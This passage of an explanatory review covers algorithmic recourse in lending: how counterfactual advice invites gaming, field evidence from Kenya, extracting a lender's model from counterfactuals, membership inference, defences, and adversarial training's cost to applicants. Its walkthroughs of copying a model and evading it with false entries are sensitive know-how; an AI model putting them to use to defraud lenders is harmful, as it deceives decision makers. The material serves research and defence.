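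König and colleagues tested all three kinds of recourse on four artificial or partly artificial datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Where gaming was possible and worthwhile, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. In a hiring example, both recommended only that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for instance by adding more contributions. ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience. After the researchers refitted the models on the same data, the new models often rejected people who had followed the gaming advice, but accepted nearly as many ICR followers as before. ICR's advice took more effort to follow. The researchers gave every method correct causal knowledge, so the experiments don't test how badly ICR fails when the lender's causal model is wrong.

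On the one dataset where every feature was a cause and gaming was impossible, causal recourse did improve people, but only about half of them reached the good outcome. One would expect this if the advice stops at a boundary where the chance of a good outcome is one half.

### What recourse does to the error rate

Fokkema and colleagues built a general argument from the same fact. Suppose the best possible classifier rejects 1,000 people, 100 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 100 errors. Now suppose all 1,000 follow advice that takes them to the boundary, where the lender approves them. In the compliant case, they become as likely to repay as people who already have the new record, so half of them default, which makes 500 errors. In the defiant case, their chances of repaying don't change, so 900 default.

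In general, if everyone starts with the best possible classifier, the error rate in the compliant case rises by

½ · Pr(rejected and follows the advice) − Pr(rejected, follows the advice and would have repaid anyway)

The rise is never negative, because fewer than half of the people the best classifier rejects would have repaid. Its size depends on how many people follow the advice and how many of them would have repaid anyway. For a given group of followers, the cost function and the route make no difference as long as the advice ends at the boundary.

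In one of their examples, the two classes are equally common and overlap, and the best classifier is wrong about 12% of the time. After everyone it rejected moves to the boundary, it accepts the entire population. The people it had already wrongly accepted, about 6% of the population, still default, and so do half of those who moved, another 25%. The error rate rises to about 31%. In the defiant case, where moving doesn't change whether a person defaults, it rises to 50%.

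The compliant result depends on counting errors, though, and error counts are a poor measure of harm in that case. Among the 1,000 people, 500 now repay, where only 100 would have done so before. The lender need not lose money either. Suppose the invented lender gains 1 from a borrower who repays and loses 9 from one who defaults, which is why it wants a 90% chance of repayment. It has 100 rejected applicants with a 70% chance. If it rejects them, it gains nothing. If they improve to 90% and it approves them, it gains 90 and loses 90, so it still breaks even. Weighted errors rise from 70, for the 70 good borrowers it missed, to 90, for ten defaults that count nine each. They rise because error rates compare the lender with one that has perfect foresight, which would have found 20 more good borrowers to approve after the improvement. Fokkema and colleagues are right that the ten who default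 may be worse off than if nobody had advised them. They also acknowledge that the conclusions might change if applicants and the lender had different losses. In the defiant case the lender does lose money, because it gains 70 and loses 270.

Their theorems also cover good but imperfect classifiers, though a poor classifier can benefit from recourse. Their experiments on three real datasets partly fit this pattern. On census data, offering recourse by Wachter's method raised a logistic regression's error rate from 21% to 30% and a naive Bayes classifier's from 18% to 76%, but lowered that of gradient-boosted trees from 15% to 5%. They suggest that the exceptions may come from classifiers that do little better than chance on the people they reject, which is a surprising explanation for a model with one of the lowest error rates in the table. On credit data, where only 7% of people belonged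 to the unfavourable class, the estimates were too noisy to show whether the pattern held. No one in these datasets had followed any advice, so the researchers trained a separate model to estimate each person's chance of a favourable outcome and drew the new outcomes from it, assuming everyone complied.

Advice can ask people to do more than just cross the decision boundary. If the causal model is right, about one in twenty people who follow ICR advice with a 95% target would still have the bad outcome. A lender can also raise its threshold in anticipation of people following the advice. Fokkema and colleagues show that in the compliant case this can reduce the error rate below its level without recourse. The same people get loans, but some of them have to lower their risk of default first.

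Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study a decision maker who chooses the rule and the explanations together to get the highest utility, knowing that people will use the explanations to decide where to put their effort. Even with the rule fixed, finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard. Choosing both means maximising a non-monotone submodular function, in which each added explanation raises utility less as the set grows and may even lower it. In the invented case, adding the pet route to a letter that already advises repaying loans would lower utility, because the applicant would probably choose the rabbits instead. On synthetic data and on real lending and credit card data, their algorithms found rules and explanations with higher utility than several alternatives did. Because this utility is the decision maker's,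 a lender that maximises it has a reason to withhold an accurate explanation.

### Paying people to game a known rule in Kenya

All of these results rest on assumptions about how people respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured people's responses in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Digital lenders there score customers on how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. The researchers built an app that recorded participants' phone use and paid them according to it.

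Participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each week the researchers randomly assigned each participant a challenge. The online appendix to a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), describes the challenges.

| Type of week | What a participant could earn, in Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|
| Control | 50 for accepting, with nothing to do |
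| Single behaviour | For example, 3 for each text sent after 6 p.m., up to 1,000 |
| Prediction, rule hidden | Up to 1,000 if the app guesses that the user is, say, a high earner |
| Prediction, rule disclosed | The same, with the formula in plain words and sliders for trying out different habits |

The researchers recorded people's natural habits in control weeks. In other weeks they rewarded a single behaviour, and they used the size of the response to estimate how hard each habit is to change. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square, so a person's best response is to change the habit by the reward divided by a cost coefficient. That coefficient was 0.035 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them. By this model, a typical participant would send about 29 more texts a week if paid one US cent per text, and make about two more calls if paid one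 cent per call. Some habits, such as the variation in texting from day to day, were estimated to be much harder to change.

They used these costs to build a rule that anticipates gaming. An ordinary linear rule picks the weights β that best predict the outcome y from people's natural behaviour x. The robust rule picks the weights that minimise

Σ (y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

where C holds the cost coefficients and C⁻¹β is how far each person will move once the rule rewards their behaviour. The robust rule therefore puts less weight on habits that are cheap to change. Lenders more commonly keep the rule secret and retrain it from time to time. In a simulation that the researchers chose to show how this can fail, it took more than a thousand rounds of retraining to come close to the robust rule's accuracy.

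In the prediction weeks, disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of the standard models by 23% on average, and that of the robust models by about 8%. The 2026 appendix gives the errors that the fitted model of behaviour predicts for two of the targets. For income, disclosure raises the standard rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 and the robust rule's from $3.58 to $3.59. For scores on an intelligence test, both errors hardly change, so the loss of accuracy from disclosure seems to depend a lot on what the rule predicts.

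The appendix compares these costs with ones estimated from hypothetical survey questions, which are much cheaper to collect. In the survey, seven phone habits seemed about equally hard to change, but in the experiment the hardest cost about a hundred times as much to change as the easiest. A robust rule built on the survey costs still had a lower predicted error for income after disclosure ($3.64) than the standard rule.

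This is good evidence that people change their behaviour to suit a rule they know, and that disclosure can make a rule less accurate. We can learn little from it about improvement, because sending more texts does not make anyone richer, and Björkegren and colleagues left out behaviours that affect the outcome. The analysis covers only the weeks in which participants accepted the challenge and uploaded their data, and these participants may be keener to respond than most borrowers. On the other hand, 1,000 shillings is a small prize next to a loan, so borrowers may have more reason to respond.

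### Harmless gaming and verification

Gaming doesn't always harm a lender. Björkegren and colleagues note that if everybody can game a rule equally well, all scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The lender only has to raise its threshold, as in the rabbit example, although applicants still have to make the effort. Gaming hurts predictions when some people find it easier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It can even help if the people who find it easy are the ones the lender wants, because the effort then helps identify them.

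Verification also removes some of the problem easily. A lender that verifies income and loans is at little risk from false entries about them, and it can drop questions it can't check. People do adjust unverified answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. But verification stops only false entries. If the applicant really has three rabbits, an inspector will confirm her record, even though owning them makes her no more likely to repay.

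In the rabbit example, the lender would do better to ask about whatever made pets predictive and verify the answer. In the population described above, pets carry no information about repayment once the lender knows who owns a home, so a model that includes home ownership would give pets no weight and nobody would gain by acquiring any. Home ownership may itself only be correlated with wealth, and buying a house to get a loan might not make someone a better borrower, but few people would do it because it costs too much. However, the lender doesn't always know why a feature is predictive, and dropping the feature without replacing it makes the model less accurate. König and colleagues give this as their reason for changing the advice rather than the model. Björkegren and colleagues object to sorting features into safe and unsafe, because people can change most behaviours with some effort or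 expense.

Some gaming may also be justified. König and colleagues say this about gaming models that perform morally questionable tasks, and Miller and colleagues note that calling gaming bad and improvement good usually reflects the interests of whoever runs the system. If a lender wrongly rejects an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant harms nobody by buying three rabbits to get the loan.

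The remaining defence is to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt this can work for long, because details leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

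## How much of a model its counterfactuals give away

A lender that keeps its rule secret may still send a counterfactual to every applicant it rejects. Wachter and colleagues favoured this kind of explanation partly because it keeps the model's workings hidden. But a counterfactual also shows where the decision boundary runs. Outsiders can collect counterfactuals and use them for model extraction, which means building a copy of a model, called a surrogate, from its answers to queries. For a linear model, one counterfactual can be enough to build the surrogate.

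### What one letter reveals about a linear rule

If the invented lender allows every feature to change and measures straight-line distance, the rejected applicant's closest counterfactual is (3.667, 1.333, 0.333). Subtracting her record, (3, 2, 0), leaves (0.667, −0.667, 0.333), which is a third of (2, −2, 1). The shortest change under a linear rule points along its weights, so she learns the lender's weights up to scale. The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, so putting it into 2I − 2L + P gives her the constant, 5. She knows which side of the boundary the lender approves because it rejected her. She can't tell whether the lender uses 2I − 2L + P = 5 or 4I − 4L + 2P = 10, but both rules approve the same people.

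Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one closest counterfactual reveals the boundary of any linear classifier, however many features it has, when closeness is measured with a differentiable (smooth) distance, such as straight-line distance. The result covers logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. It matters for lending because banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models, as they note.

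An attacker with only one answer has to know which distance the lender uses. If the lender first divides income by a spread of 5,000 euros, as in the earlier example, its advice becomes 2,500 euros more income, one loan fewer and half a pet. An attacker who assumed equal scales would infer the weights (0.5, −2, 1), which give income a quarter of its true weight. She can avoid this error by collecting answers for three different applicants. Each new record lies on the boundary whatever the scaling, and three points determine a plane unless they lie on one line.

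Answers that change only one feature reveal the same plane. Suppose the lender gives the applicant three alternatives and allows partial repayment of a loan. The new records are (4.5, 2, 0), (3, 0.5, 0) and (3, 2, 3), and all three satisfy 2I − 2L + P = 5. Earning 15,000 euros more, repaying one and a half loans and getting three pets therefore all raise the score by the same amount, so the weights are again in the ratio 2 : −2 : 1.

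A lender that minimises the sum of the differences and sends a single counterfactual reveals less each time. If its letters always recommend more income, one letter shows only that income moves the score at least as much per unit as any other feature. Otto and colleagues prove that, with such a distance, p + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals are enough to recover the model, where p is the number of features, so three are enough in the invented case.

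| Record (I, L, P) | Income at which the lender would approve |
|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 45,000 euros |
| (3, 1, 0) | 35,000 euros |
| (3, 2, 1) | 40,000 euros |

The first two rows show that having a loan hurts an applicant's chances as much as an extra 10,000 euros of income would help them. The first and third rows show that having a pet counts as much as 5,000 euros of income.

Rounding to whole loans and pets hides part of this. The nearest approved record by straight-line distance becomes (3.5, 1, 0). An attacker who read the weights off the difference, (0.5, −1, 0), would wrongly conclude that pets don't count and that a loan matters twice as much as 10,000 euros of income. Single-feature answers now give only a range for each weight. If the applicant must repay at least two loans to be approved, a loan is worth at least 7,500 euros of income and less than 15,000. If the applicant instead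 needs at least three pets, a pet is worth at least 5,000 euros and less than 7,500.

This protection disappears if the lender reports income exactly, because the three answers in the table already use whole loans and pets. The lender could also round incomes up to the next 10,000 euros. The table would then show 50,000, 40,000 and 40,000, and a pet would seem to be worth twice its true value. But the first applicant would have to earn 5,000 euros more than she needs for approval.

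### Learning the same rule from decisions alone

Label-only extraction uses only approvals and rejections. An attacker who knows that the lender rejects the applicant at 30,000 euros and would approve her at 60,000 can repeatedly test the midpoint of the range that must contain the threshold. Nine trials locate the threshold to within 100 euros. Repeating this for each row of the table takes 27 trials, compared with three using counterfactuals. Otto and colleagues credit Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek with showing in 2005 that decisions alone can recover a linear classifier to any chosen accuracy with a manageable number of queries.

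Even decisions the attacker did not choose can reveal the outcomes of other cases. If a linear rule rejects (3, 2, 0) and approves (4.5, 2, 0), it must also reject anyone with two loans, no pets and an income below 30,000 euros. Otto and colleagues generalise this reasoning into an optimisation problem that identifies every record whose decision is already certain, without recovering any weights.

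Keeping a linear rule secret therefore does little to protect it, even if the lender explains nothing, and counterfactuals mainly reduce the number of queries needed to recover it. The 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that explanations in general have the same effect.

### Training a copy of a neural network

A neural network's decision boundary can be curved or jagged, so one counterfactual reveals only the part near it. Attackers instead train a surrogate on many of the model's answers and measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original agree. A faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes, so it can help someone find them.

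Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, published the first such attack that used counterfactuals. The attacker submits a record, receives the decision and a counterfactual, and trains the surrogate on both records with their decisions, so each query supplies one example from each class. The targets were neural networks trained on Adult, COMPAS and a default-prediction dataset of 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users. DiCE generated the counterfactuals. The table shows the surrogate's fidelity when the attacker has records from the right population but doesn't know the network's architecture, and the explainer doesn't use the training data.

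| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 89.1% | 90.1% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 96.9% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

Knowing the model's architecture made little difference. On Adult, an attacker who knew only each feature's separate distribution reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while an attacker who generated records at random reached 84% to 86%. Fidelity also rose when the service returned several counterfactuals per query.

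The gap between the last two columns probably exaggerates what counterfactuals add. The label-only surrogates predicted the true outcome for 76.1% of people on Adult and 77.9% on the credit card data, almost exactly what a model would score by giving everyone the more common answer. These surrogates had probably learned to do little else, and they could still agree with the original model on 81% or 88% of records if the original gave that answer about that often. On this reading, the attacker with random records did only a few points better on Adult than a copy that always gave the same answer. On COMPAS, the label-only surrogate did worse when the attacker knew the architecture (71.4%) than when they didn't (85.0%), which also suggests a problem in training.

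Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, survey 25 attacks that use explanations, 13 of which are extraction attacks. They argue that the right baseline is the same attacker without the explanations, and point out that many studies also change the optimiser, query strategy or architecture.

### Correcting boundary shift

Aïvodji and colleagues treat a counterfactual like any other approved record, which leads to a systematic error. Suppose a surrogate uses only income, for people with two loans and no pets. It is trained on a rejection at 30,000 euros and a counterfactual approved at 45,000, and it separates the two most confidently with a threshold halfway between them, at 37,500. The lender's real threshold is 45,000. If the attacker had started from a person earning 10,000 euros, the surrogate's threshold would have been 27,500.

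Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) call this problem decision boundary shift in *DualCF*. Their attack submits the counterfactual as a new query to get a second counterfactual. If the first counterfactual is 45,500 euros, slightly above the threshold, the second might be 44,500, slightly below it. A surrogate trained on this pair places its threshold at 45,000.

They prove that a counterfactual and the counterfactual of that counterfactual are enough to copy a linear model exactly. Suppose the hypothetical lender aims for a score of 0.9 instead of 0, so that its advice is safe. Its counterfactual for the applicant is (3.867, 1.133, 0.433). If she treated that record as a boundary point, she would estimate the constant as 5.9, which is too high. The lender's counterfactual for the new record is (3.467, 1.533, 0.233), with a score of −0.9. The midpoint of the two records, (3.667, 1.333, 0.333), lies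 on the boundary.

The DualCF experiments on nonlinear models used two artificial datasets and three real ones: 20,052 credit records, 10,459 HELOC applications and 506 Boston housing records. Queries came from a quarter of each dataset, and fidelity was averaged over 100 runs at each number of queries. With few queries, DualCF had higher fidelity than Aïvodji's method and two label-only attacks on all five datasets. The gaps narrowed as the number of queries grew, because a good surrogate can be trained on decisions alone if there are enough of them. DualCF calls the explanation service twice for each starting record, so counting starting records instead of calls would overstate its efficiency.

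On the real datasets with few queries, straight-line distance gave the attacker better surrogates than summed distances did, which is consistent with the linear theory. Raising the minimum approval probability for counterfactuals from 0.6 to 0.9 barely affected the attack, because the networks were so confident that even records with a high probability of approval lay close to the boundary.

DualCF needs the lender to explain approvals as well as rejections, and few approved borrowers ask how they could have been turned down. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore assume that only rejected applicants receive counterfactuals. They change how the surrogate learns from them. If q is the surrogate's estimated probability of approval for a counterfactual, the loss on that record is

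−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) − ln 2 if q < 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

All other records keep the ordinary loss. Under ordinary training, a counterfactual labelled "approved" would have a loss of 0.69 at q = 0.5, and the only way to reduce it would be to move the surrogate's boundary away from the counterfactual. The one-sided loss does not push the boundary away. In the income example, the rejected record at 30,000 euros pushes the surrogate's threshold upwards, and the counterfactual stops it close to 45,000.

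The results are averages over 100 surrogates, each trained with 400 queries to a target network with two hidden layers. In the table, the attacker does not know the target's architecture.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss, real records | One-sided loss, real records | Ordinary loss, random records | One-sided loss, random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| COMPAS | 91% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
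| Taiwanese credit cards | 90% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| HELOC | 90% | 95% | 91% | 93% |

These figures are better evidence than the 2020 ones because the two classes were equal or nearly equal in size in all four datasets, so a surrogate that always made the same prediction would match the original only about half the time. However, fidelity varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 12 points.

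### How many counterfactuals a curved boundary takes

Dissanayake and Dutta also ask how fast a copy can improve in principle. A ball centered on the rejected person that just reaches the closest counterfactual has no approved record inside it, so it touches the boundary at the counterfactual and shares a tangent plane with it there. The line from the person to the counterfactual is perpendicular to that plane. Each closest counterfactual therefore gives one point on the boundary and the boundary's slope there, even if the model is nonlinear.

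If the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved records stays inside it, the tangent planes form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, around the region. The polytope fits more tightly as counterfactuals accumulate. For a smooth boundary, d features and a large number n of random queries, the share of records that the copy gets wrong shrinks in proportion to

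n^(−2/(d−1))

Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features, about 23 times as many with ten, and 2,048 times as many with 23 features. Measured errors on Adult and HELOC fell faster than the formula predicts, so it overstates how much having many features protects a model.

Few real models have a convex approved region. The boundary of a common type of neural network (one with ReLU units) consists of flat pieces, and one closest counterfactual on each piece is enough to reconstruct it. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells. If the boundary passes through k cells, and each cell attracts the counterfactuals of at least a share v of all possible records, n random queries recover the whole boundary with a probability of at least

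1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

For 50 cells and a share of 1%, this bound guarantees a probability of at least 10% after 400 queries and 99.8% after 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows k and v for a real lender's model, as Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge.

Counterfactuals reveal a decision tree's thresholds directly. In the earlier example, the applicant's nearest approved record, (4, 1, 0), shows both the income threshold and the loan threshold. A second query, for the record (3, 2, 2), returns (3, 2, 3) and shows the pet threshold. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses provably nearest counterfactuals, like those from the exact solvers described earlier, to extract single trees and tree ensembles. Otto and colleagues report that this attack reconstructs decision trees exactly, with guarantees on the number of queries.

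### Why a copy helps with evasion

To test the real model, an attacker has to submit an application each time, which carries a name and may leave a mark on a credit file. With a copy of the model, the attacker can run any number of trials in private. Once the invented applicant has the lender's rule, she can work out that claiming three pets she doesn't have would be enough for approval, and she can do the same calculation for other people.

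An evasion found on a copy is useful only if it transfers to the original model. Many of Szegedy and colleagues' altered images transferred between networks. Aïvodji and colleagues describe extraction as a first step towards finding adversarial examples, but they did not measure how many of the changes found on their surrogates would also work on the original models.

A surrogate's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the original model, is an imperfect guide to how well it helps an attacker evade that model. Most ordinary records lie well away from the boundary, where the two models agree, while the smallest evasions land just past it, where they are most likely to disagree. An attacker relying on a surrogate with its threshold shifted to 37,500 euros might claim an income of 38,000, and the lender would still refuse. Attackers can allow for such errors by going further past the surrogate's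 boundary, as Freiesleben expects some to do, for instance by declaring five pets instead of three.

Evasion also helps extraction. The most informative queries for a label-only attack are records close to the decision boundary, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier attackers generated adversarial examples to find them. A counterfactual service returns such records on request.

People can also have honest reasons to copy a model. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could pool the answers they have received to estimate their chances before applying formally, since a credit card application can lower their credit score.

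### Whether a record was in the training data

The distance between a person's record and their counterfactual can also suggest whether the lender trained its model on that record. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so an unusually large distance suggests that the record was among them. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022), Martin Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel use this for membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023), a paper on recourse that leaks less, describes two versions of the attack. One compares the distance with a threshold, and the other estimates a likelihood ratio using shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacks succeeded against a wide range of recourse methods, and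 they outperformed attacks based on the model's loss when the data had enough features. The invented lender would leak very little this way, because one borrower among thousands has little effect on a boundary that depends on three weights and a constant. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) turns to attacks designed for synthetic data.

### Defences and what they cost honest applicants

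Limiting the number of queries is the simplest defence. A lender that answers only real applications from identified people already has a strict limit, and most of the experiments allow more queries than that. But surrogates did well with a few hundred queries, and a linear rule can be recovered from only a handful of letters, which a few applicants could share. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their queries can all be sent in one batch and look like those of ordinary users, so monitoring has little to detect. An attacker can also spread the queries over several false identities. A strict limit affects honest applicants more than attackers, because honest applicants can no longer try out different plans before choosing one.

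Wang and colleagues suggest explaining only rejections. This does little harm to honest people and stops DualCF, but it does not stop Dissanayake and Dutta's attack, which uses only explanations of rejections.

Some lenders might send robust counterfactuals, which stay valid if the record shifts slightly in any direction. Suppose the invented lender's counterfactuals must stay valid for shifts of up to 0.2. The applicant's new record moves from (3.667, 1.333, 0.333) to (3.8, 1.2, 0.4), and the change she has to make grows from 1 to 1.2, though the advice now leaves room for error. Otto and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the 0.2 margin can still recover the rule from one robust counterfactual and one ordinary decision if the distance is differentiable, and from p + 1 of each otherwise.

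If the lender adds random noise of typically 2,000 euros to the income it recommends, about half of its letters will give too low a figure, and people who follow them exactly will be rejected again. An attacker who averages 100 such letters can reduce the error to about 200 euros. Oksuz and colleagues survey image experiments in which a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the attacker's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

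Differential privacy is a more formal way of adding noise, with enough randomness that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's record was in the data. This protects past borrowers from membership inference, but it isn't designed to hide a rule that applies to everybody. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) tests it against extraction by applying it to the model, the counterfactual generator, or both, and assesses the quality of the resulting counterfactuals. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of extraction on tabular data, cites earlier work that found a three-way trade-off between privacy leakage, predictive performance and explanation quality.

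A lender could also use the record of a real borrower it approved as the counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta compared this with other kinds of counterfactual on HELOC, using their one-sided loss and measuring fidelity on real records.

| What the lender returns | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Closest record, straight-line distance | 95% | 96% |
| Closest record, summed distance | 95% | 96% |
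| DiCE record with four features frozen | 94% | 95% |
| Nearest real approved case | 95% | 96% |
| Robust record (a method called ROAR) | 92% | 95% |
| C-CHVAE record | 80% | 82% |

Using real cases as counterfactuals did not protect the model, and it discloses another customer's data. Otto and colleagues mention proposals to anonymise these cases, which would make the explanations somewhat worse. Only C-CHVAE made a large difference, and only one dataset was tested. This is probably because its counterfactuals tend to lie well inside the approved region and so reveal less about the boundary. However, applicants who follow them have to change more than they need to.

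Wang and colleagues also suggest adding superfluous features to the model and its counterfactuals to mislead attackers. This would mislead applicants too, as the invented lender's question about pets already does.

Watermarking instead makes a stolen copy recognisable. The owner arranges for any surrogate to inherit a hidden pattern, such as unusual answers to a few chosen records, and can later test a suspicious service for it. Applicants are little affected unless their record is one of those chosen. But as Aïvodji and colleagues note, a watermark does not help against someone who uses the copy privately, as an evader would.

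Lenders could also stop giving explanations, perhaps on the grounds that the model is a trade secret. Oksuz and colleagues found that some attacks still work, because attackers can derive their own explanations from the model's predictions or from a surrogate. *Cutpurse* also studies attackers who have no counterfactual service. Withholding explanations forces an attacker to make more queries, but it also prevents a rejected applicant with a single application from learning what would have changed the decision.

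## What adversarial training does to the cost of recourse

A lender that can't keep its rule secret can try to make the rule harder to evade, usually by adversarial training, which teaches the model to keep its decision when someone alters a record slightly. But recourse also changes the decision by altering the record, ideally only slightly, so a model that resists attackers may require larger changes from honest applicants. Experiments show this effect for the standard form of adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether other forms have the same effect and whether requiring larger changes leaves applicants worse off.

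### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training chooses the model f that minimises the average loss ℓ, a measure of how wrong the model is about past cases. Adversarial training lets an imagined opponent change each record by some δ, up to the attack radius ε, and minimises the loss after the opponent's best move:

min over f of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

For a neural network, no formula gives the opponent's best move, so training approximates it with an attack such as PGD. For a linear score there is a formula, which Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, derive for an opponent who may change every feature by up to ε. Let y be 1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. The product y·f(x) is positive when the model is right, and the loss falls as the product grows.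 To make it as small as possible, the opponent moves every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the product by ε|w_k| for feature k. Training therefore minimises the average of

ℓ( y·f(x) − ε Σ |w_k| )

The invented lender's weights are 2, −2 and 1, so their absolute values sum to 5. With a radius of 0.1, the opponent can change a record by 1,000 euros, a tenth of a loan and a tenth of a pet, moving the score against the label by 0.5. Adversarial training therefore treats a borrower who repaid and scored 0.3 as if she had scored −0.2.

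The lender can reduce this penalty by shrinking all the weights or by dropping a feature. The table shows how each change would affect the rejected applicant, assuming the other weights stay fixed when the pets feature is dropped.

| Score | Distance to approval | Distance to a score of 1 | Change to every feature at once that brings approval | False pets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2I − 2L + P − 5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.6 | 3 |
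| I − L + 0.5P − 2.5 (all halved) | 1 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2I − 2L − 5 (no pets) | 1.06 | 1.41 | 0.75 | No number is enough |

Halving the model's weights and constant approves the same people, so it gives the lender no added protection. It still raises the measured cost of recourse if the method aims at a fixed score above the threshold, because each change to the applicant's features now raises the score half as much. If the method instead uses Wachter's formula with λ fixed at 1 and a target of 0, halving lowers the measured cost from 0.9 to 0.69 and leaves the applicant's new score further below the target, at −0.46 instead of −0.3. Measured cost or validity can therefore change even when the decision boundary hasn't moved.

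Dropping pets moves the boundary, so the applicant needs 6% more effort to be approved and can no longer get there by lying about her pets. It also does harm that an average over rejected people can hide. Someone who earns 30,000 euros and has one loan and one pet used to score exactly 0, which was enough for approval, and now scores −1, which puts her 0.35 from approval. The average cost of recourse for the two women is now 0.71, lower than the 1 that the first applicant faced before, although neither woman is better off.

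### Which features survive

Adversarial training drops a feature that separates the two classes too weakly, whether or not people can fake it. Suppose a logistic regression has a single yes-or-no column for having three or more pets. Among the 1,000 applicants described earlier, 28% of those who repay have that many pets (210 of 750), compared with 16% of those who default (40 of 250), a gap of 0.12. An opponent with a radius of 0.06 can close this gap by lowering every repayer's entry by 0.06 and raising every defaulter's by the same amount. The model's best weight on pets is then zero.

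The same reasoning applies to home ownership, which does predict repayment in that population. Of those who repay, 60% own their homes, against 20% of those who default, so a radius of 0.2 removes that feature too. A radius between 0.06 and 0.2 would remove the gameable pet column and keep home ownership, but only because pets happen to be the weaker predictor.

An adversarially trained logistic regression with many columns ignores all of them once no column's class averages differ by more than 2ε, so it gives everybody the same answer. This calculation assumes an attacker who can change home ownership by a fraction, such as a fifth of a house, which no real attacker can do. The radius ε comes from work on images, where any pixel can change a little.

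### Higher costs at a fixed radius

Krishna and colleagues measured the effect on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks at radii of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, where 0 is ordinary training. They generated recourse with Wachter's method, C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and ROAR. Growing Spheres, by Thibault Laugel and co-authors, samples random records in a widening ball around the person until one gets the wanted decision. ROAR, by Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju, looks for recourse that still works if the model changes somewhat. Krishna and colleagues defined cost as the straight-line distance to the new record, and validity as the share of recourses that got the wanted decision.

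Recourse cost more under the adversarially trained models, and the difference generally grew with the radius on all three datasets. Validity fell, reaching zero on average at radii above 0.2. On Adult, the differences were much the same for deeper or wider networks. In a map of the records around one person in the Adult data, there were fewer valid recourses nearby when the network had been trained at a radius of 0.25.

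The rise in cost is believable, but the collapse in validity needs careful interpretation. The searches ran with limited computing resources, so a validity of zero means only that the methods found no valid counterfactuals within their budget. Krishna and colleagues conclude that searching for counterfactuals takes a lot of computation when models are robust.

The models may also have stopped being useful at those radii. Krishna and colleagues plot accuracy on attacked records, which improves with adversarial training, but don't report accuracy on unaltered ones. If their features lay between 0 and 1, as they did when Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same three datasets, a logistic regression trained at 0.2 would ignore every column unless at least one column's average differed by more than 0.4 between the classes. At 0.3 the difference would have to exceed 0.6, so a column that is true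 of 70% of one class and 20% of the other would no longer be enough. A model that rejects everybody offers no recourse, whatever changes a person makes. A model that approves everybody would also score badly on validity, because the formula as printed divides the number of working recourses by the size of the whole test set, including people who need none.

### What the theorems add

For Wachter's method on a linear model, Krishna and colleagues prove that the cost under the ordinary model and the cost under the robust one differ by at most

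λ(2|w| + Δ) / ( |w| (|w| − Δ) )

where w is the ordinary model's weights and Δ is a limit on how far adversarial training can move them. The proof covers differences in both directions, so the theorem would hold just as well if robust models made recourse cheaper. Only the experiments show that the cost rises.

The bound also contains a slip. It starts from a closed form in which λ multiplies the whole change, but the derivation given earlier and the neural network formula in the paper's appendix have λ only in the denominator. The extra λ makes the bound shrink to zero as λ does, which is when Wachter's method gets close to the true distance. Suppose the invented lender drops pets, which moves its weights by 1. With λ at 0.01, the applicant's cost rises from 0.999 to 1.059, a difference of 0.06, but the bound allows only 0.012. Removing the extra λ and restoring the gap m, which is also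 missing from the proof, gives a bound of 3.5, which holds but is more than three times the distance she has to cover.

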